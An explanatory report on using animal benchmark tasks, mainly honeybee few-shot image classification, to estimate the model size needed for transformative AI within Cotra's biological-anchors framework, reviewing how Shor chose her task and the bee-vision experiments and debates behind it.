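# Biological benchmark tasks for estimating the model size needed for transformative AI

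## Why animals are used to estimate the size of a future AI model

A biological benchmark task is one that both an animal (or a part of its brain) and a machine-learning model can perform, and on which researchers compare the computation each needs. Forecasters use these comparisons to estimate how large a model would have to be to count as transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Most of this work goes back to Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Cotra's working test for TAI is economic growth ten times faster than today's, which she described in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan as an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

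That definition specifies the software's effects but not its form. To have something she could estimate, Cotra imagined a single trained model general enough that many copies, deployed widely, would bring about the change. She thought a "virtual human" that could do remotely whatever a human worker can do, about as well and as cheaply, would be sufficient, though perhaps more than necessary. The human brain is the obvious starting point because it already does all that work, and people can at least try to estimate how much computation it performs. A biological anchor is a quantity like this, measured or estimated in living things and used as the starting point for an estimate about AI.

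### What it costs to train and run a model

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, also called weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), gives the example of a network that receives a million photographs, each labeled "dog" or "cat". After each photograph, training shifts the parameters slightly to make a right answer on similar photographs more likely.

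Computation is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers, and computing speed is measured in FLOPs per second (FLOP/s). Coefficient Giving's *brain computation report* lists the V100, a chip then common in AI work, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for roughly $10,000, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for roughly $1 billion.

Running a trained model on one input takes one forward pass, a single run through its calculations. Training takes an enormous number of forward passes, plus the work of adjusting the parameters after them, so the total computation is roughly the computation per example times the number of examples. A larger model does more arithmetic on each example and, on the trends Cotra relied on, also needs more examples to perform well. She estimated that a model ten times larger needs about 100 times as much computation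 to train.

Forecasters want to know the size of a model that does not exist yet because they can use it to estimate how much computation training would take, and then when somebody could afford it. A size estimate that is ten times too high makes the estimated training cost about a hundred times too high. Of the training runs that Cotra used as references in 2020, the one that took the most computation was for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft. It used about 10²³ FLOP and cost roughly $1 million.

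### Model size and parameter count

Here "model size" means the computation a model needs to run, in FLOP/s, and "parameter count" means the number of learned weights. People call both "size", and readers of this literature often confuse them.

In a plain network, model size measured in FLOP/s rises with the parameter count. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per forward pass, so a hypothetical network with 1 billion parameters uses about 2 billion FLOP per pass. Its size is 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s if it makes one pass per second and 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s if it makes ten, even though the parameter count is the same.

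In other designs, parameter count is an even weaker guide to computation. A convolutional network, used to process images, applies the same parameters at many places in the picture, so it does far more arithmetic with each one. Cotra gives the chess computer Deep Blue as an example of a program that does a great deal of computation with few learned parameters. Her opposite example is Google's GShard, a "mixture of experts" network that uses only a small fraction of its parameters on any given input. Two systems with equal parameter counts can therefore differ in FLOP/s by orders of magnitude. Cotra began with FLOP/s because it is easier to compare across designs, from ordinary programs to pure machine learning. People also use FLOP/s to estimate the brain's computation, whereas there is no agreed parameter count for a brain.

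Engineers can often run the same network faster or slower, so comparisons of size between models and brains only make sense at a common pace. Cotra therefore uses the subjective second, the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. In her example, quoted in a 2022 guide to her framework by the research group Epoch AI, a person reads three or four words of easy prose per second. A language model that performs a thousand times as many FLOP/s as the brain, but processes 3,000 or 4,000 words per second, performs about as many FLOP per subjective second as the person does.

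### Cotra's report in outline

Forecasts based on brain size predate Cotra's. In the interview with Filan, she traced them to the 1990s and to writers such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, who estimated the computing power of the human brain, extrapolated the falling price of computation, and expected human-level AI about when hardware matching the brain would cost $1,000 or $10,000. Their predicted dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. She objected that they counted the price of a computer powerful enough to run a brain but left out the work of finding the program, which for a neural network means training.

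Her own estimate therefore takes more steps. She starts from the FLOP/s of the human brain, using a study by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. In Coefficient Giving's *new report on how much computational power it takes*, he wrote that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. She converts that figure into the FLOP/s of a transformative model, and then into a parameter count. The parameter count determines the amount of training data, and the two together determine the training computation. These steps assume that the developer has only the algorithms of 2020. She then projects better algorithms, cheaper hardware and growing budgets to find the year in which the required computation becomes affordable. Her median was about 2050, with huge uncertainty. She told Filan that her answer for the training computation spanned about 22 orders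 of magnitude.

Between the parameter count and the training bill stands one more quantity, the effective horizon length, which is how much subjective time a model must act before it gets one useful piece of feedback. A model that predicts the next word of a text finds out at once whether it was right, so its horizon is about a second. A model that has to write a novel or prove a theorem before anyone judges the result might have a horizon of months or years. In Cotra's formula

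training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per piece of feedback × number of pieces of feedback

the number of pieces of feedback rises with the parameter count. The horizon, in the middle, was her largest single source of doubt.

Cotra worked through a small example that bases its model size on animals. The aim is a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. This requires meta-learning, or learning how to learn, because training has to produce a system that can itself learn new tasks quickly. People need some hours to get good at a new game, so Cotra set the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She chose the model's size by looking at which animals learn complicated new behaviour. The evidence for mice seemed solid to her and the evidence for smaller animals more ambiguous, so she placed the model between a bee and a mouse, at 10¹¹ FLOP/s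 and 3 billion parameters. Her data formula (1,700 times the parameter count to the power 0.8) then gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ pieces of feedback. Multiplying this by the horizon and the model's FLOP/s gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price. Her printed working has 10¹¹ where the parameter count belongs, but her total matches 3 billion. She thought the cost adequately explained why nobody had built such a model by 2020.

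Cotra's six anchors are the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution, the computation in one human brain from birth to age 32, the information in the human genome, and three neural-network anchors that differ only in their horizon (short, up to about 17 minutes; medium, up to about 12 days; long, up to about 32 years). Only the neural-network and genome anchors depend on a model size derived from the human brain. The genome anchor uses the brain's FLOP/s but replaces the parameter count with the number of bytes in human DNA. The evolution and lifetime anchors estimate total training computation directly, without assuming a model size, although Cotra reused her guess about how machine-learning designs compare with brains when she set the spread of the evolution estimate. According to Epoch AI, she gave the three neural-network anchors a combined weight of 65% and the genome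 anchor 10%, so three-quarters of the forecast's weight depends on the conversion from brain to model.

### What a brain estimate leaves out

An estimate of the brain's computation contains no information about how efficiently the algorithms of a given year use computation, so it can't by itself determine how much a transformative model needs. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a forecaster in 1980 with the same knowledge of neuroscience would have arrived at the same figure as a forecaster in 2020. If both had assumed that a transformative model needs as much computation as the brain, they would have implied that algorithms made no progress in those forty years. In fact, progress was fast. Epoch AI cites a finding that algorithms for computer vision became 44 times more efficient between 2012 and 2018 alone.

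One way to fill the gap is to compare human inventions in general with nature's. In the interview with Filan, Cotra compared cameras with eyes, which are smaller, sharper and much cheaper to make, and solar panels with leaves, which convert sunlight less well but are far cheaper to make. The human version was usually worse, often by a couple of orders of magnitude, though it kept improving. She adjusted her estimate down because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does, and settled on a model about ten times the size of the brain. She readily admitted that this is a judgment call. Cameras and leaves are also quite different from neural networks, and choosing other inventions or other measures of merit can give a different number.

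A benchmark task replaces the analogy with a measurement on neural networks themselves. The researcher finds a task that a brain and a model perform equally well, counts the computation on both sides, and divides:

efficiency ratio = computation the brain uses on the task ÷ computation the model uses for equal performance

A ratio above 1 means that the model gets by with less computation than the brain. The forecaster then applies the ratio to the human brain:

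required model FLOP/s = human brain FLOP/s ÷ efficiency ratio

In an invented example, an animal's brain uses 1 billion FLOP on a task, and a model reaches the same score with 10 million. The efficiency ratio is 100, so if the human brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a transformative model should need about 10¹³ FLOP/s. If the model had needed 10 billion FLOP, the ratio would have been 0.1 and the estimate 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the same tenfold adjustment that Cotra made by judgment. If an inefficient program from 1980 had needed a trillion FLOP, the ratio would have been 0.001 and the estimate 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The method therefore accounts for the weaker algorithms of 1980, because the brain figure stays fixed while the ratio changes with the algorithms.

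However, this division implicitly makes the large assumption that a ratio from one brain on one narrow task roughly holds for the human brain on the work that would transform an economy. The arithmetic doesn't support this assumption, so it needs a separate argument. A bad choice of task can also make the ratio nearly meaningless.

A human brain would be the ideal comparison, but in 2020 this was hardly possible, at least for whole brains, because no model was close to the right size. In 2021, Karnofsky estimated that the largest models were a little smaller than a mouse brain and less than 1% the size of a human brain, while a "large" model from before 2020 was closer to the size of a honeybee's brain. Small animals were used because their brains were similar in size to existing models. A bee has to see, remember, learn and make choices with a brain whose estimated computation is similar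 to that of models already trained, so researchers can ask whether those models were about as capable as bees.

Even a rough comparison with animals puts some limits on the forecast. If a transformative model needed ten orders of magnitude more training computation than Cotra estimated, the models of 2020 should have been far less capable than a fruit fly, whose brain is about a hundred times smaller than a bee's. If it needed ten orders of magnitude less, those models should have matched primates or large birds. Neither looked right in 2020. This check still leaves a range of many orders of magnitude, which is why a task with a score would be useful.

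### Few-shot image classification

Forecasters have looked most closely at few-shot image classification for this purpose. In this task, a person, animal or model sorts new images into categories after seeing only a few labelled examples of each. For example, a child who has never seen an otter, a heron or a tortoise is given two labelled photographs of each, then asked which of the three animals appears in a new photograph. This is a three-way two-shot problem. In general, an "n-way k-shot" problem has n categories with k examples of each. An ordinary image classifier trains on thousands of labelled pictures per category and is only used on those categories, while a few-shot classifier is given new categories each time.

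Six photographs are far too few to train a network from a random starting state. To succeed, a model needs either knowledge that carries over from related pictures or an efficient way of learning from new examples, and its designers usually supply this by training it on a long series of small problems of the same form. The task is therefore a modest case of meta-learning. It is arguably relevant because Cotra thinks a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as people do. Ordinary training is far less efficient. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Cotra equates to some 3,000 years of reading at a human pace, yet she judged it much less useful than a person for nearly every job that involves language.

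Few-shot classification is also a practical task for comparing animals with AI, because computer scientists publish scores on it and biologists have trained honeybees to do something quite similar. In 2021, an Open Philanthropy intern compared the two literatures and calculated an efficiency ratio. Karnofsky cites the result in support of Cotra's framework, because the most impressive honeybee abilities the intern could find seemed to be within reach of AI systems.

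## How a benchmark task is chosen

Eleni Shor, the intern who compared honeybees with image classifiers, posted the work on the forum LessWrong in 2021 under the username guicost, with the title *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* She had to pick one task from the many that biologists have set bees. She doesn't list her criteria in one place, but her reasons for keeping or dropping tasks come down to these:

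- The task should test an ability that plausibly matters for transformative work.
- It should be among the hardest things the animal can do.
- Both biologists and machine-learning researchers should have studied it.
- The animal should be tested on images it didn't see in training.
- The scores of animal and model should fit on one scale.

No task she considered does well on every criterion, and some of the criteria conflict. For instance, a task that is very hard for a bee may be hard because the bee's brain is badly suited to it, which would make the computation the brain uses for it difficult to interpret.

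### Why arithmetic would be a bad choice

Shor explains the need for relevance with the example of adding numbers. A computer can add two six-digit numbers in one FLOP. A person takes a couple of seconds and uses some significant fraction of the brain, so at Joe Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the human brain, the sum takes around 10¹⁵ FLOP or somewhat more. The efficiency ratio is about 10¹⁵. A forecaster who divided the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by that ratio would conclude that a transformative model needs about one FLOP per second.

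The ratio is useless for forecasting, even though it is a good measurement of how people and computers add, because the brain does this trivial job with machinery that evolved for other purposes and because adding is a tiny part of what makes a human worker useful. Computers have been better than people at arithmetic for decades without causing the kind of growth Cotra has in mind.

The same thing happens with any task on which a very simple program can match the animal. The ratio becomes enormous, and the predicted model becomes absurdly small. A forecaster therefore wants a task that tests something closer to general ability, and Shor looked for one among learning tasks.

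### The argument from learning

Her case for few-shot image classification runs as follows:

1. A model that is very good at learning new tasks quickly could learn transformative tasks, and so have a transformative impact.
2. Few-shot learning is a form of meta-learning.
3. Performance at few-shot image classification can therefore serve as a proxy for the ability to learn new tasks.

The claim about transformative tasks is true only of a system that can learn hard enough tasks. A bee quickly learns which flowers are worth visiting, but no amount of training will teach it bookkeeping. The speed at which a system learns easy tasks is separate from the difficulty of the tasks it can learn at all, and a few-shot test mostly measures speed. Fast learning may also be unnecessary. A model that had learned most human jobs during a long and expensive training run could change the economy even if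 it were slow to learn new ones, in which case few-shot performance would be the wrong thing to measure.

It's also unclear how much "learning to learn" a few-shot test requires, because the score doesn't distinguish efficient learning from knowledge carried over from related pictures. The model Shor eventually used converts each image into a list of features with a trained network, then fits a simple linear rule to the new examples, so nearly all its information about images comes from earlier training. Shor points out that, in the extreme case, a classifier that had memorised a huge number of labelled pictures similar to the test pictures would score very well without showing much ability to learn.

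Whether bees learn from "few" examples depends on how the examples are counted. Computer scientists count distinct labelled examples. Bees in these experiments see few distinct pictures, usually fewer than ten by Shor's account, but they see each one many times. In *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task*, bumblebees learned to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign. They needed 20 to 30 choices before they did better than chance, and after 70 choices they were right at least 92% of the time. Shor guesses, without much confidence, that bees need the repetition more to understand the task than to learn the pictures.

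There is evidence that repetition also changes what a bee learns. *Categorization of visual stimuli in the honeybee Apis mellifera* (Benard, Stach and Giurfa, 2006), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which researchers trained bees on a single pair of complex patterns, one with a reward and one without, and then tested them on simplified versions that kept only the basic layout. After 21 trials, the bees couldn't tell the two simplified versions apart, and they preferred the original rewarded pattern to its simplified form. After 42 trials, they chose the correct simplified version and showed no preference between it and the original. Both groups saw the same two images in training, so a computer scientist would call both cases "one-shot", but only the bees with more practice learned something general.

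The final step, from few-shot scores to learning ability in general, is an assumption. Shor offers no evidence that systems with better scores on small image problems are also better at learning to do jobs. She acknowledges that the theoretical case for the task is "not very strong" and says she chose it mainly because both fields had already studied it. Her argument makes few-shot classification a much better choice than arithmetic, but it doesn't show that it is better than other learning tasks.

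### What the animal already knows

Prior knowledge makes the choice harder. If an animal evolved to do a task, natural selection may have built part of the answer into its brain, so a high score may reflect inheritance as well as learning. A model's designers control its training data and can check what the data contains, but nobody can list what a newly hatched bee already knows. A forecaster could avoid this problem by picking a task that the animal never evolved to do, but then, as with arithmetic, there is no reason to expect its brain to do the task efficiently.

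The two errors push the forecast in opposite directions, but they won't necessarily cancel out. Inherited knowledge lets the bee reach a given score with less computation, which lowers the efficiency ratio and makes the predicted transformative model too large. Wasteful use of the bee's brain raises the ratio and makes the predicted model too small.

It is difficult to find out what a bee is born with, as research on symmetry shows. In *Symmetry perception in an insect*, Giurfa, Eichmann and Menzel (1996) trained some bees to choose symmetrical patterns and others to choose asymmetrical ones. When shown new patterns, the symmetry group chose symmetrical ones more often than the other group chose asymmetrical ones, and also came closer to them and hovered longer in front of them. The researchers concluded that bees are predisposed to learn symmetry. Benard and colleagues point out that this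 predisposition could be innate or come from earlier foraging, since most flowers in the field are symmetrical. Tests on bees that have never seen a flower should distinguish between these explanations, but *Getting to the start line*, a review of how bees find their first flowers, describes the evidence from such bees as mixed.

A task at the other extreme is unlike anything the animal meets in nature. In *Duration discrimination in the bumblebee Bombus terrestris*, for example, bumblebees learned to choose between yellow circles that flashed for longer or shorter times. The bees are very unlikely to have inherited knowledge of the answer, but they could be using far more computation than the task needs.

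Shor proposes using photographs of natural things, such as flowers and landscapes, in an artificial setting. She calls this a "happy medium", though she says that is debatable. The pictures are close enough to what bees normally see that their brains shouldn't be hopelessly inefficient at the task, while the particular categories and odd viewpoints make it less likely that bees have a ready-made answer. The bees in her chosen experiment did no better on flowers than on less familiar subjects, which gives her view some support. However, two of the four categories were flowers that looked very similar to each other, and this extra difficulty could have hidden an advantage on flowers.

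The boundary between natural and unnatural tasks is also blurry. *Bees recognize human faces using feature configuration* (2010) quotes Martin Giurfa on an experiment with photographs of people. He thought that the bees saw the pictures as "strange flowers" because they came with sugar. *Configural processing enables discrimination* similarly suggests that bees may handle faces with the strategies they use to recognise flowers and other food sources. If so, a bee can use evolved machinery on a task its ancestors never faced, which makes the middle course more plausible but inherited knowledge even harder to rule out.

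### Difficulty, new images and a common scale

Shor wanted a task near the limit of a bee's abilities because an easy one might use very little of what its brain can do. She judged the one she chose to be among the hardest in the bee-vision literature, based on two review articles and the citations she followed from them. She says she did not search systematically.

A larger problem is that people tend to rate difficulty by how clever the behaviour looks. Bees can apparently learn the concepts "above" and "below", since they fly to whichever display has a shape above a reference mark, whatever the shape is. Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018), in *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, filmed bees doing this task. The bees made stereotyped flight movements and inspected the elements one after another, which let them solve it without needing the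 concept.

Computer models of the bee's visual system also suggest that a task that looks sophisticated may have a shortcut, because an animal that moves in the right way can leave its brain much less to compute. *A neuromorphic model of active vision* (MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which 50 simulated neurons in the lobula, a late stage of visual processing, pass signals to a learning circuit. The model takes in five overlapping patches of a picture one after another, as a bee would while flying past. It learned to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign, and did best when it scanned only part of the pattern, such as the lower half.

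Few tasks meet the requirement that both fields have studied them. Shor's impression was that bee researchers mostly use artificial images such as gratings and stylised shapes, whereas the standard machine-learning benchmarks she had in mind consist of photographs. A forecaster who relies on published work must therefore choose among tasks that both groups studied for reasons other than measuring efficiency ratios.

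An animal tested only on its training pictures may simply have memorised them, so the test needs new images. The animal must also be able to tell the new images from the old ones, or a correct choice shows only recognition, not generalisation. In their review, Benard and colleagues describe an experiment in which bees learned to choose striped discs by the direction of the stripes, and then did so with unfamiliar discs. In a separate check, however, the bees failed to tell apart two of the training discs whose stripes ran in the same direction, so they may not have seen the unfamiliar discs as new. The reviewers concede that a strict reader could find controls missing from every experiment they cover, but they think the evidence as a whole strongly suggests that bees can sort images into categories.

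Scores need a common scale because the same percentage means different things in different tests. A score of 60% is well above chance with four options but only slightly above it with two. The test must also make it possible to score well above the animal. One commenter on Shor's post asked whether low-resolution pictures contain too little information for anyone to score well. Shor replied that the best classifiers reached about 90% on images of comparable resolution, so scores well above the bees' were possible.

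### The experiments that Shor rejected

The symmetry experiment of Giurfa and colleagues has the clearest results. According to Discover's *A Bee Sees (Symmetry)* (1996), the team mounted eight feeding stations on a wall near the hive, each with three feeding tubes behind black-and-white patterns. Half the bees found the reward behind the only symmetrical pattern of the three, and the other half found it behind the only asymmetrical one. The patterns kept changing, so no bee could succeed by remembering a single picture. Benard and colleagues describe the tests, in which the bees faced twelve new patterns, six symmetrical and six asymmetrical, with no reward. The bees did poorly at first, then improved abruptly from the seventh test onwards.

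Shor gives the accuracy as about 85%. Discover reports 75% for the bees that learned asymmetry and 90% for those that learned symmetry. The bees did transfer what they had learned to new images, and by that criterion the experiment is better than the others she rejected. She still rejected it because sorting glyphs by symmetry is much simpler than the few-shot problems that computer scientists use. Giurfa told Discover that he doubted it was an incredible cognitive performance. He suspected that the bee's visual system might contain a neuron that fires in response to symmetrical things, although he had no evidence for one. If he was right, a forecaster who assumed the task used a large part of the bee's brain would get a ratio nearly as misleading as the one from arithmetic.

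Human faces look like a much harder test. In 2005 Adrian Dyer and two colleagues showed bees black-and-white photographs from a standard test of face recognition. A drop of sugar solution marked the target face and a drop of bitter quinine marked the other. Five bees completed the training, while two others never learned the warm-up task and stopped coming back. In unrewarded tests, the five chose the target more than 80% of the time, and they still recognised it next to faces they had never seen. The Apiarist's *The eyes have it*, a beekeeper's account, also notes that they failed when the photographs were upside down.

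A later experiment, reported in *Does Holistic Processing Require a Large Brain?*, confirmed the basic ability with more bees. Twelve honeybees learned to distinguish two faces and chose correctly 86.3% of the time. When only the inner parts of the faces were visible, their accuracy was 60%. It rose to 85.5% when the researchers put the same outer part around both inner parts, although the outer part gave no clue about which face was correct.

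Shor found Dyer's result very impressive but rejected it because it wasn't a few-shot experiment. She also noticed that the bees never saw a second photograph of the same person, so they may have memorised one picture. The bees had more training than she describes. She writes that the researchers hadn't specifically trained them to distinguish between human faces, but the warm-up used a photograph and a schematic drawing, and the bees' choices fell to near chance when a second real face replaced the drawing. They then needed about ten more feeding trips, with roughly ten choices on each, to reach 80% accuracy. The bees learned one difficult distinction through long practice, rather than a new category from a few examples.

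Shor called the experiment with paintings a very strong candidate. Wen Wu and colleagues, in *Honeybees can discriminate between Monet and Picasso paintings* (2012), trained bees on five pairs of paintings, each a Monet and a Picasso, and rewarded them for choosing one of the two artists. In machine-learning terms, this is a two-way five-shot problem. The team also checked that the bees weren't relying on brightness, colour or the fineness of detail. Inherited knowledge is less of a concern than with flowers because bees have no evolutionary reason to tell artistic styles apart, as Wu told Scienceline in *Impressionist or cubist?* (2012).

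The bees reached about 75% accuracy on the paintings they had trained with. According to NeuroDojo's summary, *Bees don’t know much about art, but they know what they like* (2012), their accuracy usually fell close to chance on new paintings by the same artists. In a passage quoted by The Apiarist, Wu's team reported that the bees scored above 50% in six of eight such tests and took this as a sign of weak generalisation. This is thin evidence, because bees that were guessing would score above 50% in at least six of eight independent tests about one time in seven. Greyscale versions of the paintings gave better results, with little or no significant difference in accuracy between old and new pictures in most cases.

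Shor instead chose an experiment in which bees match photographs of flowers, plant stems and landscapes by category, because its images were more like those in machine-learning datasets. The low scores on new paintings in the other experiment are arguably a stronger reason for her choice. When an animal performs only slightly better than chance, almost any classifier can match it, so the efficiency ratio depends on how small a model the forecaster tries.

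### Would counting be a better choice now?

Researchers have learned more about how bees judge number since 2021, but the basic finding dates from 2009. In *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, Gross, Pahl and colleagues trained bees to match patterns with the same number of elements. Bees that had learned to tell two from three could also tell three from four without further training, but they failed to tell four from five, four from six or five from six.

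Critics objected that bees in number experiments might be responding to visual texture instead of number, because a picture with more items usually has more fine detail. Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues recalculated the properties of earlier test images in *Stimuli that fit* (2026), including the coarse detail that bees rely on, which previous analyses had left out. They concluded that the bees were responding to number itself. In *A numerical bias in honeybees*, bees learned to choose between two and four items while number changed together with either the items' total size or the space they covered. When researchers later separated these cues, most of the bees' choices followed number, although some individuals switched between cues and favoured size or spacing when the cues conflicted.

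These are better controls than Wu or Dyer had for their purposes, and the tests use new displays. A choice between two options is also easy to score for both a bee and a model. But counting to four is even further from transformative work than sorting photographs is, and it may take very little computation. In *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, Vasas and Chittka (2019) simulated a bee that estimates number by flying over each item once at close range. Each item produces a change in brightness, and the four model neurons keep a fading tally of the changes. This was enough to match the choices of real bees in a task that involved ordering numbers from zero to six, and the model did better than the bees at choosing zero over two.

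A bee's brain has about a million neurons. If a forecaster used neuron counts as a crude substitute for computation, the four-neuron model would give an efficiency ratio of 250,000 and a transformative model of about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what one V100 chip could do in 2020. The comparison is unfair, since the four neurons depend on signals from other visual cells and on a well-chosen flight path, and Vasas and Chittka think a real brain might need tens of neurons for the task. They also mention a 1993 model with 480 units and 50 inputs that estimates the number of items, up to five, directly from an image. Using that model would give a ratio of about 2,000, so the choice of counting model would change the forecast by a factor of more than a hundred.

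## Matching a honeybee and an image classifier on the same task

Shor's honeybee data come from an experiment that Shaowu Zhang, Mandyam Srinivasan and two colleagues ran at the Australian National University and published in 2004. They tested whether bees can group natural images by kind, as monkeys and pigeons can. Shor compares the bees' performance with a score, published in 2019, that an image classifier called MetaOptNet achieved on a standard set of small photographs. The bees and the classifier were tested on different images, so Shor had to judge how comparable the two scores are.

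### The maze experiment

Zhang's team built a maze with three chambers in a row. At the entrance, a bee saw a sample picture on a disc 18 centimetres across and flew through a hole in the middle of it. A transparent film at the far end of the second chamber let the bee see four more pictures on the back wall of the third. Each had a tube in its centre, but only the tube in the correct picture led to sugar water. The researchers counted the first tube the bee landed on as its choice.

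The sixteen pictures were divided into four groups, each with one star-shaped flower, one round flower, one plant stem and one landscape. In training, the bees saw only the first group, and the correct choice was always the picture identical to the sample. The researchers changed the sample and reshuffled the four choices every ten minutes, so a bee couldn't succeed by always returning to the same picture or spot. Testing began on the third day of training, after about 80 rewarded visits per bee.

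| Test | What the bee had to find | Bees | Visits | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning test | The identical picture, from the training group | 19 | 1,132 | 60% |
| Identity test, second group | The identical picture, from a new group | 14 | 797 | 62% |
| Identity test, third group | The identical picture, from a new group | 12 | 383 | 61% |
| Category tests (three) | A different picture of the same kind | 10 in each | 262, 256 and 281 | about 60% |

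Shor's comparison is based on the category tests. The sample still came from the training group, but the four choices came from another group, so none of them matched it exactly. Sugar was behind the picture from the same category. The bees had been trained only to find an identical picture, but they chose the one from the same category about 60% of the time, by Shor's reading of the published charts, compared with 25% for guessing. They also succeeded with the fourth group of pictures, which they had not seen in training or in the identity tests.

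The team ruled out several simple explanations. When all five pictures in the maze were the same grey flower, the bees chose at random, so they weren't smelling the sugar. After the sample changed, they showed no preference for the most recently rewarded picture or position. They could match coloured samples to grey versions of the same pictures, so they didn't depend on colour. The team also trained bees to choose between two pictures from one category, such as two round flowers. The bees were right 63% to 78% of the time, where chance was 50%, so they could tell the pictures apart, at least when trained to.

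Two features of the design may have raised the scores a little. First, the researchers left the sugar in place during the tests, because bees that find nothing stop coming. Each bee made about 26 to 28 visits to each category test, so it could learn from the sugar while being tested. To limit this, the researchers tested for only ten minutes at a time, about two visits per bee, with at least 40 minutes of ordinary training in between. Second, the team marked about 20 bees for the experiment, but only eight remained after eleven days. If the bees that kept coming back were also the better learners, the average overstates how well the others would have done.

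### How clearly the bees saw the pictures

A score of 60% for finding an identical picture is unimpressive, since the task requires no generalisation. Shor noticed that the bees did just as well when they had to match by category, and concluded that their eyesight limited them more than their ability to learn.

She estimated that each of a bee's eyes has a resolution of about 100×100 pixels. She inferred from the transparent film that the bees chose from the second chamber, some way from the pictures. She then calculated from the maze diagram that each picture covered about 20×20 pixels of the bee's view. At that resolution, a landscape is little more than a blue band above a green and brown one.

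Her figures can be checked roughly by assuming that the 100 pixels are spread evenly over a field of about 180 degrees, which is this report's assumption, not hers. Each pixel then covers 1.8 degrees, and 20 of them cover 36 degrees. A disc 18 centimetres wide fills 36 degrees from about 28 centimetres away, a plausible distance for a maze of this kind. The estimate may still be too coarse. The experiments in *Effects of object motion on visual acuity in honeybees* used flowers 3.1 degrees wide as a size at which bees can distinguish shapes, and on these assumptions such a flower would be less than two pixels across.

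A flying bee can also change the resolution at which it sees a picture, by approaching it or sweeping past the part that interests it, while a classifier has to work with the pixels it is given. In *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task*, bumblebees kept scanning the regions of a pattern they had learned to use, and they still recognised the pattern when only part of it was present.

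In a comment on Shor's post, Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, suggested that the bees' scores may also be low because bees sometimes want to do something other than collect the sugar. A bee might know the right picture 90% of the time but fly to it only 60% of the time. Researchers can't tell from the maze results whether a bee chose the wrong picture because it couldn't tell the two apart or because it wasn't trying to get the sugar.

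If poor eyesight or low motivation held the bees back, their brains are capable of more than 60% accuracy. A fair match would then need a more accurate model, which would probably use more computation. The efficiency ratio would fall, and the predicted size of a transformative model would increase.

### Horridge's case against picture recognition in bees

In *What does the honeybee see and how do we know?* (2009), the biologist Adrian Horridge argues that bees don't recognise pictures at all. He rejects several conclusions from papers he wrote with Zhang and Srinivasan.

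On Horridge's account, each region of the bee's eye feeds detectors that respond to areas and to edges. The visual system adds up the responses over the region and keeps only a few totals, which he calls cues. *What the honeybee sees* lists some of them, including how broken up the pattern is, how much of it is black or coloured, the length of its edges and the angle of a bar or grating. Later experiments added others, such as whether the edges radiate from a centre or circle around it. Adding up the responses destroys the layout of the picture. A bee remembers which cues went with the sugar and roughly where they were. It accepts a new picture when it detects the same cues, which observers call generalisation.

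One of his examples is a 1995 experiment by Zhang's group, in which bees learned to choose a thick black ring over a black spot of the same area. The group concluded that the bees had memorised the shape. Horridge repeated the training with the same patterns and gave the bees further tests. He found that they had learned to avoid the spot because it put black next to the reward hole, and had no memory of either shape.

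A few cues could be enough for the sixteen pictures in the maze. Zhang's team measured the brightness of all of them, and in every group the landscape was the darkest. A bee that could tell only whether a picture was the darkest of the four would always be right when the sample was a landscape and right a third of the time otherwise, for an average of 50%. If it also had a cue that picked out plant stems, and guessed between the two kinds of flower, it would average 75%. Real bees scored 60%, which they could have reached by using two such cues quite unreliably.

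The bees must also have had some way of telling the flowers apart, because their choices after a star-shaped sample differed from their choices after a round one. But they could have done this using radiating and circular edges, which are both on Horridge's list. Zhang and his colleagues concede much of this. They thought the bees combined simple features with some information about layout, and wrote that the bees might only be comparing the responses of several neural channels, with no concept of a flower or a landscape.

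The equal scores on identity and category tests fit both accounts. Shor takes them as a sign that the bees lost no accuracy by generalising and that their eyes limited their scores. If Horridge is right, the bees used only the cues that pictures in a category share, which would also produce equal scores. The check with pairs of pictures from one category doesn't decide between the accounts either. It shows that bees can learn cues that separate two round flowers, but they may have ignored those cues in the maze.

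Some of his other objections matter less here. He complains that ten-minute tests let a bee visit twice and do better the second time, and he reports that a result on illusory contours disappeared when he shortened the tests and added baffles to the apparatus. By his own estimate, though, the extra visit adds a few points to a borderline score, which is far too little to explain the gap between 25% and 60%.

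Other biologists think bees are more flexible. In *Bee visual processing more complex than thought*, Adrian Dyer describes bees that used either a point-by-point match or a more sophisticated sense of how the parts fit together, depending on their training. He thinks this makes ecological sense because a bee sees its home tree from many distances but may always see a flower from five centimetres. *Functional Significance of Labellum Pattern Variation in a Sexually Deceptive Orchid* adds evidence that pollinators learn the fine markings of individual flowers. It also cites the experiments with faces, paintings and landscapes as evidence against the older, coarser models of insect vision. But Horridge reinterprets results of this kind, so they can't settle the dispute without further tests of what the bees had learned.

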